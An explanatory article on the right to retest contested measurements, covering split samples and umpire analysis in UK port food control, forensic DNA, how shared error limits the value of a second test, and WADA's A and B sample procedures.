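# Split samples, counter-analysis and the right to retest contested measurements

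## What is a right to retest, and why does it exist?

A right to retest lets someone who stands to lose by a measurement demand a check on it. Sports bodies, food authorities, traffic courts, transport employers and metal traders all use some version of it. The regulated party is the person or firm whose treatment depends on the result, such as an athlete facing a ban or an importer whose cargo sits in a port. A retest is any further measurement made to check the first, on the same or new material. Many schemes rely on a split sample, in which officials divide one sample at the outset, test one part and seal another for later. A counter-analysis is a second analysis for the party that disputes the first.

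*Beyond reasonable doubt* (2012), an article from the Society of Chemical Industry, describes a dispute over a consignment of figs at a British port. Sampling and analysis before shipping had shown that the harvest was compliant. Because mould grows in patches, health officials at the port took three sub-samples. They divided each into three portions: one for the public analyst (the official food chemist), one for the importer and one in reserve. The public analyst found aflatoxin B1, a toxin that moulds produce, above the safe limit of 2 micrograms per kilogram, but the importer's laboratory disagreed. The reserve portions then went to the Government Chemist, the UK's official umpire on food measurements, whose staff test every sub-sample three times, on separate days.

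After the first failure, the importer turned to its own laboratory. It could instead have written off the figs, asked for the analyst's worksheets to look for a mistake, or argued that the officials had sampled a mouldy patch and should sample again. The harvest had by then passed two analyses and failed one, but UK officials settle such cases by the umpire's figure, not by majority.

### Thresholds and wrong decisions

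The limit of 2 micrograms is a threshold, a value at which the legal treatment of an item changes. Every reading carries some uncertainty, so an inspector applying a threshold can make two kinds of error. The inspector may reject an item that conforms, which is a false positive when the test looks for a breach. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012) calls the chance of this error the producer's risk. The consumer's risk is the chance of a false negative, in which the inspector accepts an item that does not conform.

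If an authority fails a product only when the reading is clearly above the limit, it will reject fewer compliant cargoes but let more non-compliant ones through. UK law takes this approach to mould toxins in rice. Officials reject a lot only if the sample exceeds the limit beyond reasonable doubt, after allowing for measurement uncertainty. Some disputes still arise despite that allowance. In a review of the disputes that reached the office in 2024, the Government Chemist (2025) reported 0.021 milligrams per kilogram of the pesticide acephate in a sample of frozen okra, against a limit of 0.01. With uncertainty included, the range was 0.013 to 0.030, all of it over the limit.

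JCGM mentions measuring again as a possible decision besides accepting or rejecting an item. The value of a second measurement depends on what changes between the two. The entry *repeatability condition of measurement* in JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology describes repeated measurements made within a short time, with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location. Repeatability is the agreement between results under those conditions. When, in JCGM's terms, the locations, operators and measuring systems differ, and possibly the procedure too, the agreement between results is called reproducibility.

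A laboratory's measurements can be highly repeatable and still all be wrong, for instance because its staff calibrated an instrument against a bad standard. Repeating the measurement on that instrument will give the same wrong figure, but a laboratory with its own standard may expose the error. Error from a cause that affects both measurements, such as the bad standard, is called shared error. The more error two measurements share, the less useful the second is as a check on the first.

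### Five remedies

Legal systems answer a disputed result in five ways, and each way can expose a different set of mistakes.

Testing the sealed part of a split sample checks for errors made with the other part after the sample was divided, such as a mislabelled tube or a misread instrument. An error made before the division, such as an officer writing the wrong name on the bottle, affects both parts, so the second test does not detect it.

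Taking a new sample also checks for mistakes in collection, because someone repeats that step too. But the new material can really differ from the old. Figs from another corner of the container may have less mould, so a clean result from them does not prove the first result wrong.

The party may also have its own expert do the analysis. At UK ports, officials call the importer's portion the "defence sample". *Retesting Failed Laboratory Samples* (2013), guidance from the Suffolk Coastal Port Health Authority (SCPHA), lets the importer choose the laboratory, provided that it is accredited for the test and is not the one the port used. Because the defence sample is one part of a split sample, the chemistry may be the same as in an official test of a sealed part, but the importer chooses the analyst and gives the instructions.

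Documentary review is an expert check of the records, with no new measurement. It is cheap and catches mistakes that have nothing to do with chemistry. In one of the 2024 disputes, the official laboratory had reported 0.08 milligrams per kilogram of bifenazate, another pesticide, in passion fruit. Before the Government Chemist received the reserve portion, the official laboratory found an error in its calculation and reissued the report as "not detected". Documentary review is less useful when the mistake left no trace in the records, as when a technician swaps two tubes but writes down what should have happened.

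Finally, the parties can send the matter to an umpire laboratory, a third laboratory that neither side controls. In food law it is often called a "referee". The Government Chemist's laboratory has had this role since 1875, but in a paper on its legal position, the Government Chemist (2015) knew of no legal definition of the role. The paper's working description is impartial analysis to help resolve disputes over results that two independent parties have obtained. Such an umpire normally acts after a counter-analysis, though SCPHA allows an importer to go straight to the umpire in exceptional cases.

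### Seven choices in every scheme

Whoever drafts a retest right has to settle seven questions. UK ports have settled most of them. Many were still open in American criminal courts when a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, surveyed the law in *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996).

1. Who may ask? In UK food control the authority, the food business and a court can each have a sample sent to the umpire, according to the Government Chemist's guidance for applicants. In the United States of 1996, some jurisdictions gave defendants a right to examine physical evidence and read it as including a right to test.
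2. By when? Food spoils and trials begin. Applicants to the UK umpire have to state how much of the statutory time remains. The American committee listed the timeliness of a defendant's request among the unsettled questions.
3. Who pays? Under SCPHA's terms the importer pays for its own analysis. If the two results conflict, the port pays half the umpire's charge. An importer who skips its own analysis and goes directly to the umpire pays all of it.
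4. Who tests? The National Research Council committee asked whether any other laboratory would do or whether the defence had to supervise the work, whether a government laboratory was acceptable, and whether the prosecution could attend.
5. What material do they test? It may be a part of the original sample or a fresh one. Sometimes the first test legitimately uses everything up. The committee's suggestion for that case was to let the defendant's expert watch, and failing that to fall back on full records.
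6. What counts as agreement? Suppose the limit is 2.0 and two laboratories report 2.1 and 1.9. The numbers are almost the same and the verdicts are opposite. If they report 2.1 and 9.0, the numbers are far apart and both fail the product. A scheme can compare numbers or verdicts, and the choice will decide some cases.
7. What follows from disagreement? The first result may lapse, a court may hear both experts, or an umpire may decide. At UK ports the umpire's decision binds everyone, and a counter-analysis that agrees with the port's finding binds the importer.

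Drafters also have to think about the party who never requests a retest. The committee wondered whether a prosecutor could tell the jury that the defendant had passed up the chance, and found the law "far from clear".

### The argument from forensic DNA

The same committee explained why a retest is worth the trouble. A DNA analyst who matches a crime-scene profile to a suspect's then calculates how rare the profile is. The answer may be one in many millions, but it measures only the chance of a coincidental match. If somebody mixed up two tubes, the profile's rarity is irrelevant. *Ensuring High Standards of Laboratory Performance*, the chapter on laboratory error in the National Academies' report, recommends accreditation, proficiency tests and a second reader for every result, and accepts that mistakes will still occur.

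Some commentators wanted to deal with the remaining risk by estimating each laboratory's error rate and including it in the figure the jury hears. The committee thought this unworkable, partly for statistical reasons. If a laboratory passes 1,000 proficiency tests without a mistake, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate, *L*, solves (1 − *L*)^1000 = 0.05, which gives 0.30%. A laboratory with one mistake has a limit of 0.47%. Both could have a true rate of 0.10%, but a jury might still think the first one much better. No laboratory runs nearly enough proficiency tests to tell them apart.

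A laboratory's past errors are also a poor guide to its current error rate once it has fixed their cause. Cellmark, a commercial DNA laboratory, made two false matches in 125 test samples in 1988 and 1989, changed its sample handling, and made none in the next 450. Pooling all 575 samples gives a false-match rate of 0.35%, which the committee considered wrong for the Cellmark of the mid-1990s.

A court needs to know whether the laboratory made a mistake with the particular sample in the case, and a retest checks this directly. The committee therefore concluded that the chance to have the testing repeated is a wrongly accused person's "best insurance". It set conditions that each remove a way for one mistake to affect both results. Investigators should divide the evidence as early as they can, ideally before anyone extracts DNA from it, and different people should handle each part. The laboratory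 should store the unused part away from the analysed one. Any repeat should be done by people who were not involved in the first test, preferably in another laboratory.

The argument is very strong for the problem the committee had in mind. Two competent laboratories that type the same good stain should get the same profile, so a retest readily reveals a swapped tube. The argument is weaker for a concentration near a legal limit, where two competent laboratories can get results on opposite sides of the limit by chance. Retesting also doesn't help if the stain had no connection with the crime, because every laboratory will confirm the same misleading match. This is why the committee put so much weight on the chain of custody. The committee cared most about false positives because American justice regards a false conviction as worse than a false acquittal. A food regulator worried about poisoning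 may rank the two errors differently.

### Discipline, fairness and acceptance

A right to retest plausibly gives laboratory staff a reason to take care and keep good notes, since they know a rival may test the other half of the sample, but the evidence for this here is thin. The passion fruit correction came while a dispute was pending, and the laboratory might have found its error anyway. The right also puts pressure on complainants. The committee observed in the National Academies chapter that allegations of mishandling lose credibility when the people making them have refused a retest. This seems a little hard on defendants, because in 1996 it was unsettled whether prosecutors could obtain the results of a retest that the defence had commissioned and preferred not to use. Even an innocent client's lawyer therefore had reason to hesitate.

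Fairness is a separate reason for the right to retest, and courts have tied it to the right to a fair hearing. The authority decides when to sample and which laboratory to use, and the regulated party receives the result. Having its own portion of the sample lets that party respond with evidence. How much this helps depends on who pays for the analysis. The UK umpire usually charges £250 plus tax, which the Government Chemist estimates is about 5% of the real cost. Public funds cover most of the rest when the case is in the public interest. In the 1990s, American courts disagreed about when the state had to pay for a poor defendant's DNA expert.

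People may also accept a bad result more readily from a laboratory that has no stake in it. The Government Chemist says umpire analysis supports public and industry confidence and keeps many disputes out of court, though the office is assessing its own work. The six 2024 cases it described at least show that the umpire does not simply side with whoever complains. One was still open, and in the passion fruit case the official laboratory had withdrawn its finding. Food businesses had referred three of the others and lost all three: the okra, a basmati rice with 2.30 micrograms of aflatoxin B1 against the limit of 2.0, and some melamine bowls. The bowls released less formaldehyde than the maximum but failed because the release rose between the first test and the second. A port health authority had referred the sixth case, which ended in the importer's favour. The umpire could find only traces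 of the pesticide propiconazole in another basmati rice, below 0.004 milligrams per kilogram, where the limit was 0.01. These six cases can't be used to estimate how often official laboratories err, because they include only results that somebody chose to contest.

### What retesting costs

Umpire analysis typically takes at least a couple of weeks, and a cargo may wait at the port all that time. The Government Chemist's staff usually analyse the sample in triplicate on each of three days, alongside blank material and blanks with a known amount of the contaminant added. Statisticians then examine the results, and a senior scientist reviews the file. If £250 is 5% of the cost, the whole process costs about £5,000 per sample, and taxpayers pay most of it.

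Tests can also miss breaches, because bacteria spread unevenly through food. One portion of a contaminated cargo may contain salmonella while the next has none. SCPHA warns importers that a clean defence sample in such a case does not make the food safe to eat, and the port may not provide an umpire portion for microbiological tests on highly perishable goods. If one clean portion were enough to release the cargo, every contaminated shipment would get a second chance to pass. Wrongful passes also get less scrutiny than wrongful failures, since an importer whose contaminated cargo has passed has no reason to ask for another test.

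## How much does a second measurement add when errors are shared?

Any result is the sum of the true value, a shared error and a separate error. Shared error can enter at several stages. An officer may contaminate a sample before dividing it, or a warm storeroom may break down the substance in both halves. The prescribed method may detect a harmless compound along with the banned one, and two analysts may misread a chart because they follow the same mistaken rule. Separate error arises independently in each measurement, as when an analyst pipettes slightly too much liquid. Some faults can cause either kind of error. For example, a badly calibrated instrument causes shared error only if the retest uses it too.

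### The shared part of the variance

Let σ² be the variance of a measurement's total error (its average squared size, if errors average out to zero), and let ρ be the fraction of σ² that comes from shared error. Assume that both measurements are equally precise and that shared and unshared errors are unrelated. Then ρ is also the correlation between the two measurements' errors. When ρ = 0, the errors are independent, and when ρ = 1, the two results are identical.

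Averaging two results leaves the variance of the shared error at ρσ² and halves the variance of the separate error, from (1 − ρ)σ² to (1 − ρ)σ²/2. The total variance is then σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore reduces the standard deviation σ, the typical size of an error, by 29% when ρ is 0, 13% when it is 0.5 and less than 3% when it is 0.9. The average of *n* results has variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*], which never falls below ρσ² however many measurements are taken, so when ρ is 0.5 the average of a thousand results is no more precise than the average of two independent ones.

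Agreement between two results is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any error they share cancels in the difference between them. That difference has variance 2(1 − ρ)σ², so independent results typically differ by 1.4σ, but results with ρ = 0.9 differ by only about 0.45σ. The pairs that agree best may therefore share the most error.

An error that is the same in both measurements can still have a variance. *Compound CMPs*, a text on chemical measurement processes from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), explains that an error that is fixed within one laboratory becomes random across many laboratories. A regulated party doesn't know whether its sample went to a laboratory that reads high or low, so from its point of view the bias is random.

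Hund, Massart and Smeyers-Verbeke (2001), in *Operational definitions of uncertainty*, divide the error of a chemical analysis into four steps, a "ladder of errors". At the top is the bias of the method, then the bias of the laboratory, then the error of the run (a given day or analyst), and finally the scatter between repeats within a run. If *q* laboratories each do *p* runs of *n* repeats, the variance of the overall average is

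method + laboratory/*q* + run/(*qp*) + repeat/(*qpn*).

The method term has no divisor. No number of laboratories reduces it as long as they all use the same method.

The value of ρ depends on which steps of the ladder the two measurements share. Suppose, for illustration, that the four steps contribute equally to the variance. A repeat in the same run shares three of them, so ρ is 0.75. It falls to 0.5 with a new run in the same laboratory, 0.25 with another laboratory, and 0 with another method. On this assumption, the nine analyses that the Government Chemist's staff typically make, three on each of three days, would remove about 39% of the variance of a single analysis. Laboratory and method bias would make up about four-fifths of the rest, which is presumably why the staff also analyse material of known content.

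Hund and colleagues leave sampling out of their ladder of errors. *Towards a unified model of errors in analytical measurement* (2000) adds a term for the matrix, the rest of the material around the substance of interest. Eurachem/CITAC's *Evaluation of measurement uncertainty from in-house precision and recovery data* (2026) gives the example of tomato ripeness, which can affect some pesticide readings in a way that is hard to model. Two halves of one tomato sample are equally ripe, so two laboratories that each test one half can make the same error.

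In practice, the steps of the ladder are not equal, and the step between laboratories is often large. Toman and Possolo (2009), in *Laboratory Effects Models for Interlaboratory Comparisons*, observe that laboratories often differ from each other by substantially more than their own stated uncertainties. *Analytical Bias* reports the same of comparisons between laboratories and between methods. This favours sending a disputed sample to a different laboratory, because much of the first laboratory's error will not recur there. Errors that laboratories share are harder to measure. Comparing laboratories that all use one method reveals their differences, but detecting an error they all make requires an outside reference value. Medical testing has better data on shared errors, because doctors can often establish later who was really ill.

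### False positives in a screening programme

Suppose a programme tests 100,000 people once each, and 1,000 of them are violators. The test detects all the violators, but it also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the 99,000 compliant people, which is 99 people. About 9% of those flagged are therefore innocent.

Now everyone flagged has a second test with the same error rates. If the errors are independent, the second test wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the 99 people who were wrongly flagged the first time, which leaves about one false finding in every ten such programmes. Suppose instead that a tenth of the false positives have a cause that would mislead any repeat, such as a legal medicine that the method mistakes for a banned drug. The second test then confirms all 9.9 of those, plus one in 1,000 of the other 89, so about 10 people remain wrongly flagged, each with two findings against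 them. The retest is still well worth having because it clears 89 of the 99, but it leaves a hundred times as many false findings as it would if the errors were independent.

Statisticians call this conditional dependence. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* defines it as agreement between two tests that differs from what chance would produce. The word "conditional" means that one compares people whose true status is the same. (Across a whole population, two good tests agree simply because both are usually right.) Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe how the error of a pair of tests depends on the correlation between their wrong verdicts. If both have a false-positive rate *f*, and *c* is that correlation among compliant people, the chance that both are wrong about a compliant person is

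*f*² + *c* × *f*(1 − *f*).

With *f* = 0.001 and *c* = 0.1, this gives the 10 people in the example. When *f* is small, *c* is almost exactly the share of false positives that a second test repeats.

A trial of contraceptives in four African countries produced numbers close to the example's. Morrison, Batting and colleagues (2024), in *True and False Positive HIV Point of Care Test Results*, followed 7,730 women who had two rapid HIV tests of different brands every three months. Whenever either test was positive, stronger laboratory tests determined whether the woman was infected. Women proved to be infected at 412 of the 48,234 visits, or 0.9%, and the false-positive rate was 0.11% per test. Both brands gave false positives at seven visits. If their errors were independent, one would expect a single such visit in roughly 20 trials of that size. Of the 103 false-positive results, 14 came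 in pairs, so the shared part was about 14%, a little more than the example's tenth. This figure is rough because it rests on only seven visits by six women.

In the same trial, requiring positive results on both tests would have reduced the visits with a false finding from 96 to seven. It would also have missed 10 of the 412 infections at the visit where they first appeared, because only one of the two tests had reacted.

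The shared part can be much larger when the second test is the same product. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed repeat stool tests for bowel cancer, which detect traces of blood. Among 1,299 patients with no recorded cancer, 129 had a positive first test, and 63 of these were positive again. If the errors had been independent, there would have been about 11 repeat positives. The correlation was 0.48. Harmless bleeding could explain this, since the second sample would contain blood too. Some of the 63 may also have had a cancer that the hospital records missed. Of the ten patients recorded as having cancer, the first test missed one, and the second test missed the same one.

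The errors that two products share can also vary between populations. In *Heterogeneity of false reactivity profiles of HIV assays*, Accrombessi, Johnson and colleagues (2025) compared 22 rapid HIV tests on uninfected blood from 14 countries. In nine of the countries, at least two products reacted wrongly to the same specimen. Three pairs of products shared false reactions in Mali but not in Zambia. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore advises each country to run this kind of check on its own population and to combine products that share few or no false reactions. Legal retest schemes could check their laboratories' methods in the same way, by sending both laboratories samples known to be compliant and counting how many both wrongly report as non-compliant.

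### Results near a limit

The screening example had only right and wrong verdicts. With a numerical limit, a party can also fail because of ordinary scatter. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and a party's true value is 1.645σ below the limit. One reading will exceed the limit 5% of the time. If the party fails only when two readings both exceed the limit, the risk of a wrongful failure drops twentyfold to 0.25% when the errors are independent (ρ = 0). It drops to 1.2% at ρ = 0.5 and to 3.2% at ρ = 0.9, which is a reduction of about a third.

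Requiring two failed tests also protects violators. Someone whose true value is at the limit or just above it has a 50% chance of failing one test and a 25% chance of failing two independent ones. If the tests' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the chance of failing both rises to 43%, so shared error weakens the protection for both violators and compliant parties.

A legislator could also protect compliant parties without a retest, through an allowance like the one UK law makes for mould toxins in rice. To match the 0.25% false-positive rate of two independent tests, a single reading would have to exceed the limit by about 1.16σ. It would then catch only 12% of borderline violators, compared with 25% for the two tests, so two independent tests are clearly better. At ρ = 0.9, however, an allowance of just 0.21σ on one test matches the two tests' false-positive rate of 3.2% and catches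 42% of borderline violators, compared with 43%. A retest that shares nine-tenths of its error variance with the original therefore has almost no advantage over a small allowance, which costs less.

### Four rules for combining results

A scheme may fail the party only if both results exceed the limit, or it may use the lower result, use the mean, or call a third test when two verdicts conflict. Calculating the same two cases under each rule gives these figures:

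| Rule | Wrongly fails a party 1.645σ below the limit: ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | Catches a party at the limit: ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Both must exceed | 0.25% | 1.2% | 3.2% | 25% | 43% |
| Take the lower | 0.25% | 1.2% | 3.2% | 25% | 43% |
| Take the mean | 1.0% | 2.9% | 4.6% | 50% | 50% |
| Third test if the two disagree | 0.7% | 2.7% | 4.5% | 50% | 50% |

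A rule that uses the lower of two results and a rule that requires both to exceed the limit always produce the same verdict, because the lower result is over the limit exactly when both are. The rules differ only if something besides the verdict depends on the result, such as a fine that rises with the reading.

The mean treats the two sides evenly. It protects a compliant party less than using the lower result, which requires both results to exceed the limit, but it catches more violators. If the true value is 1.645σ above the limit, one test catches the violator 95% of the time, the mean of two independent tests 99%, and requiring both to exceed the limit 90%. The mean suits a commercial dispute, where one side gains the money the other loses. Requiring both results to exceed the limit suits a tribunal that regards punishing the innocent as the worse mistake, but it is less suitable for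 yes-or-no findings of something dangerous, where a miss can be fatal. Fanshawe and colleagues point out that doctors looking for cancer may prefer to treat either positive result as enough.

Using a third test as a tie-breaker works like a majority vote, but the third test is needed only when the first two disagree. The weakness is that two tests disagree mostly about difficult material, and the third test gets the same material. *False Positive HIV Diagnoses in Resource Limited Settings* describes this problem in clinics that used a third rapid test as a tie-breaker. Antibodies to something other than HIV can set off rapid tests erratically, so a high rate of conflicting results is often a sign of them. The third test then also reacts unpredictably, and the diagnosis depends on chance. In the trial that Morrison and colleagues followed, 89 of the 99 visits with conflicting results were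 false alarms, so a conflict was strong evidence that the woman was uninfected. WHO's current strategy requires three reactive tests in a row for a positive diagnosis.

All the figures in the table assume that the scheme fixes the number of tests in advance. They do not hold if only a party that has failed can keep requesting new tests.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers ran into the same problem with backup equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen's teaching material, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describes two pressure sensors that should each warn of high pressure. Each can fail on its own, but both use the same pipe connection, and if solids plug it, neither sensor will detect anything. Two laboratories testing halves of one contaminated sample are in much the same position, because the contamination can affect both results.

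Rausand and Lundteigen separate the root cause of such a failure from its coupling factor, the shared feature that exposes several components to that cause. Their examples include the same design, software, staff, procedures, environment and location. Engineers can address either one. Using better components reduces both individual and joint failures, while separating and diversifying components reduces only joint failures.

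The most widely used model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, has a single parameter, β, the fraction of a component's failures that are common-cause failures. The shared tenth in the screening example corresponds to a β of 10%. Say a sensor has a 1% chance of failing between two inspections and is therefore out of order 0.5% of the time on average. Under the model, two such sensors, either of which is sufficient, are both out of order 0.0033% of the time if β is 0 and 0.053% of the time if β is 10%. In the second case, shared causes account for 95% of the time both are out.

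Voting does not reduce the common-cause term in the model. The term is the same whether a system needs one working sensor out of two or two out of three, because the model assumes that a common cause disables every sensor at once. That assumption is pessimistic, since a real shared cause may disable two sensors and leave the third working. But it does explain why a third laboratory adds little if it uses the same method that gave the other two a wrong result.

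Values for β mostly come from judgement. The international safety standard IEC 61508 assigns sensors a β between 1% and 10% based on their score on a checklist of 37 questions about matters such as separation, diversity and training. Rausand and Lundteigen find many of the questions ambiguous and the scores somewhat arbitrary. The US nuclear industry has event counts. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 1.1% of the events in which a motor-driven pump fails to start also disable its twin. If the cause is environmental, such as debris or heat, the share is 3.5%. Common-cause events of all kinds in the industry's database fell from 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020, which leaves statisticians with less data for estimating the shared part.

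People who never meet can also share errors. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write an anti-missile program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. They ran every program on a million test cases. Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, but on some inputs as many as eight failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if failures were independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail together on 127 inputs, compared with the 1,255 on which they did. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

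Shape of Code also describes a 2026 replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in which AI coding agents from five vendors wrote the programs. There were 426 joint failures in Pascal and 424 in Rust, compared with the six expected in each language if the programs had failed independently. Commentators have often suggested that the shared specification causes some of the shared mistakes, but according to Shape of Code, there is no known published study that tests this.

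### What each change removes

A retest removes an error only if it changes the thing that caused the error.

| What changes | Errors it can remove | Errors that usually remain |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst | Slips in handling, misreadings, arithmetic | Bad standards and instruments in that laboratory, flawed instructions, method, sample |
| The laboratory | Calibration, local contamination, house habits | Bias of a common method, interference from the material, sample |
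| The method | Substances that the old method confuses with the target | Contamination, decay or mislabelling before the test |
| The sample | Contamination, decay and mislabelling of the old sample | Bias of the method, and anything in the person or product that misleads it |

*HIV false positive screening serology due to sample contamination* describes a laboratory, in a region where HIV is common, that saw more weakly positive results after it installed a shared automated analyser. For 411 of 485 weakly positive or equivocal samples, a separately collected sample tested negative. The odds of a false positive were about four times higher if the tube had gone through the chemistry module first, which suggested that droplets of other patients' blood were getting into it. Retesting the contaminated tube at another laboratory would probably have produced another false positive.

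A new sample adds less when the cause of the error lies in the person tested. In the contraceptive trial, 51 women with a false positive returned for later tests on fresh blood, and 15 of them had another false positive, 11 of those at the next visit.

A second method has to avoid the source of the first one's error. *The Evaluation of a Rapid In Situ HIV Confirmation Test* found that 10.5% of double-positive rapid results in a programme in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo were false. In half of the false cases, the patient's blood reacted to a single protein, gp41, which several brands of test target. Switching to another brand that targets gp41 would not have removed that error, but a different kind of test, such as one that detects the virus's genetic material, might have.

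Sometimes the law rules out a new method. The Eurachem/CITAC guide notes that some quantities are defined by the procedure used to measure them, such as the chromium that a particular acid extracts from industrial waste under set conditions. If a limit applies to that quantity, a laboratory using a stronger acid measures something else, so its result can't show that the first one was wrong. Anyone who thinks the procedure overstates the danger has to challenge the rule, because a retest under that rule would use the same procedure.

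## What does an athlete's B sample check?

In sport, the split sample is one urine specimen divided between two bottles, A and B. A laboratory analyses the A bottle first, and if it finds a banned substance, the athlete can demand an analysis of the B bottle. As of December 2026, laboratories follow the 2021 edition of the World Anti-Doping Agency's *International Standard for Laboratories*, which a new edition will replace on 1 January 2027. Under both editions, the same laboratory normally does both analyses, and neither edition's article on the B analysis requires a different analyst or method, so only the bottle is certain to be different.

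### From two bottles to a notice

The athlete urinates into a single vessel under an official's supervision and then divides the urine between the two bottles. The laboratory keeps the B bottle sealed and screens a small portion from the A bottle. If the screen looks suspicious, staff take a new portion from the A bottle for a confirmation test. This test must be at least as selective as the screen and should, where possible, use a different extraction or analytical method. An A finding therefore rests on two analyses, and any change of extraction or method usually comes before anyone opens the B bottle.

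The laboratory reports a confirmed substance as an adverse analytical finding. Under WADA's *International Standard for Results Management*, the anti-doping organisation in charge of the case, called the results management authority, must then tell the athlete about the right to a B analysis, the chance to attend it and the right to copies of the A records. An athlete who does not ask for the B analysis in time may lose the right to it permanently. Time is short because the authority should tell the laboratory within 15 days of the A report whether to go ahead.

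WADA does not set a price for the B analysis. Each authority's rules may require the athlete who requests it to pay for it and for the laboratory's records. Under the 2027 rules, the athlete cannot delay the request until those records arrive, so a review of them may come too late to help the athlete decide whether to request the analysis.

Under WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code*, the A result alone is enough to prove a violation if the athlete waives the B analysis and no laboratory carries it out. The authority may still order the B analysis after a waiver. Once a laboratory has analysed the B sample, the charge that a banned substance was present stands only if the B result confirms the A result.

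### Opening the B bottle

The authority sets a date for the B sample analysis and offers at least two others if the athlete cannot come. If the athlete cannot make those either, or declines to attend, the laboratory does the analysis in front of an independent witness. The authority can refuse any postponement during a major event, or when the substance may break down in storage.

The athlete and up to two representatives may watch staff open the bottle, take aliquots and reseal it. Before the opening, they check the seal and the code number and sign a record. If they refuse to sign because the seal looks damaged or the number is wrong, the laboratory must stop and ask the authority for instructions. If they refuse for any other reason, staff record it and continue. The witness may not work for the laboratory or have a financial tie to either side, although WADA accepts someone from another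 part of the same university.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears doping appeals, has strictly enforced the athlete's right to attend. In the 2002 case of the Russian gymnast Irina Tchachina, the arbitrators held that an athlete must have a reasonable opportunity to observe the opening of the B sample, even when all the other evidence points to doping. In 2011 the court annulled a two-year ban on Tong Wen, a Chinese judo champion whose sample had tested positive for clenbuterol, because the International Judo Federation had proceeded with her B analysis without giving her the chance to attend.

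Neither athlete had to show that the laboratory had got the chemistry wrong. The rulings treat attendance at the opening of the B sample as a matter of fairness. This seems right, because the opening is the only stage of the analysis at which an athlete without scientific training can check anything. The rulings protect the opportunity to attend, so an athlete who has proper notice and stays away is entitled only to the witness.

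### What the B result has to show

Most banned substances have no threshold, so any confirmed amount is a violation. For these, the B analysis only has to identify the substance or a compound the body makes from it, not estimate the amount. The compound can differ from the one found in the A sample, as long as it points conclusively to the same drug.

The same test applies to drugs that have a threshold but do not occur naturally in the body. Athletes may inhale the asthma drug salbutamol, for example, up to a maximum dose. For an adverse finding, the mean of three A aliquots must exceed a decision limit, which WADA sets so that the laboratory can be at least 95% confident that the true level is over the threshold. The B sample only has to contain salbutamol. If an athlete took a permitted dose and the laboratory overstated the concentration in the A sample, the B analysis would still detect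 salbutamol and confirm the incorrect finding. WADA offers another remedy for such cases, a controlled study in which the athlete tries to show that a permitted dose can produce the reported level. The athlete has seven days to say whether to attempt it.

Detecting a substance does not prove doping if the body also makes it, as men's bodies make small amounts of the hormone chorionic gonadotrophin. Staff therefore have to measure the concentration in the B sample too, again averaging three aliquots if there is enough urine, and under the 2021 standard the mean has to exceed the threshold. For some substances, they can instead use a test of origin, such as isotope analysis, to show that the substance came from outside the body. Nobody has to compare the A and B concentrations, so an A reading of twice the threshold and a B reading barely above it count as agreement, even though a gap that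 wide might suggest that something went wrong with one of the bottles.

The test therefore counts against an athlete only if both bottles give an adverse result, which protects the athlete more than a rule requiring just one. Repeat analyses weaken this protection slightly, because the laboratory may redo a B analysis that fails quality control or is inconclusive, and the earlier result is then void. If the final B result is negative, the laboratory reports a negative finding and investigates the discrepancy, though the authority can sometimes still charge the athlete with using the drug.

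### One laboratory for both bottles

The B analysis is a good check on accidents inside the laboratory, such as a technician swapping two A aliquots or an instrument carrying over residue from the previous athlete's urine. It starts from a sealed bottle whose number the athlete or a witness has just verified, so the same accident is unlikely to happen again. But a faulty reference standard or a flawed in-house procedure may well affect both analyses.

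This is the main reason for an athlete to object to using the same laboratory for both analyses. The laboratory also has an incentive to confirm its own A result, because reporting false findings puts its accreditation at risk. Its staff know what the A analysis found, and if the B result does not confirm it, the same laboratory investigates why.

Anti-doping bodies can reply that they control laboratories in other ways. WADA regularly sends laboratories samples of known content, and they must run positive and negative controls with every test. A second accredited laboratory would also follow WADA's technical rules and so use much of the same method, and shipping the bottle would add delay and some risk that the sample decays. But good results on proficiency tests are weak evidence that a laboratory made no mistake in a particular case, as the National Research Council committee argued about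 DNA laboratories.

The size of the loss depends on how much laboratories differ. If method, laboratory, run and repeat contributed equally to the error, a compliant athlete with a 5% risk of failing one test would have a 1.2% risk of failing both in the same laboratory, and a 0.6% risk if another laboratory did the B analysis. Using another laboratory would therefore halve the risk, but that reduction of 0.6 percentage points is small compared with the 3.8 points gained by doing a second test in the same laboratory.

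WADA recognises that one laboratory's error can affect many cases. It may approve a different laboratory for the B analysis in exceptional circumstances. If a laboratory has reported false positives with a particular method, WADA may also order new analyses of other samples the laboratory reported as positive with that method. It does not need the athletes' consent, but nobody may use the new results against them.

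Sending the B bottle to another laboratory would not catch errors made at collection, such as the use of a contaminated vessel. If the drug came from contaminated meat, both analyses will correctly find it. When one of the two bottles is unusable, the laboratory may split the contents of the other and treat the parts as the A and B samples.

An athlete who thinks the test method itself is wrong has to argue that before a tribunal. Under the WADA code, arbitrators presume that approved methods are scientifically valid. The athlete must notify WADA before challenging a method, and WADA can then join the case. Laboratories do not have to produce their validation data for a method within their accreditation. WADA also does not allow a negative test of hair, nails or saliva to counter a positive finding in urine or blood.

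### EPO and atypical findings

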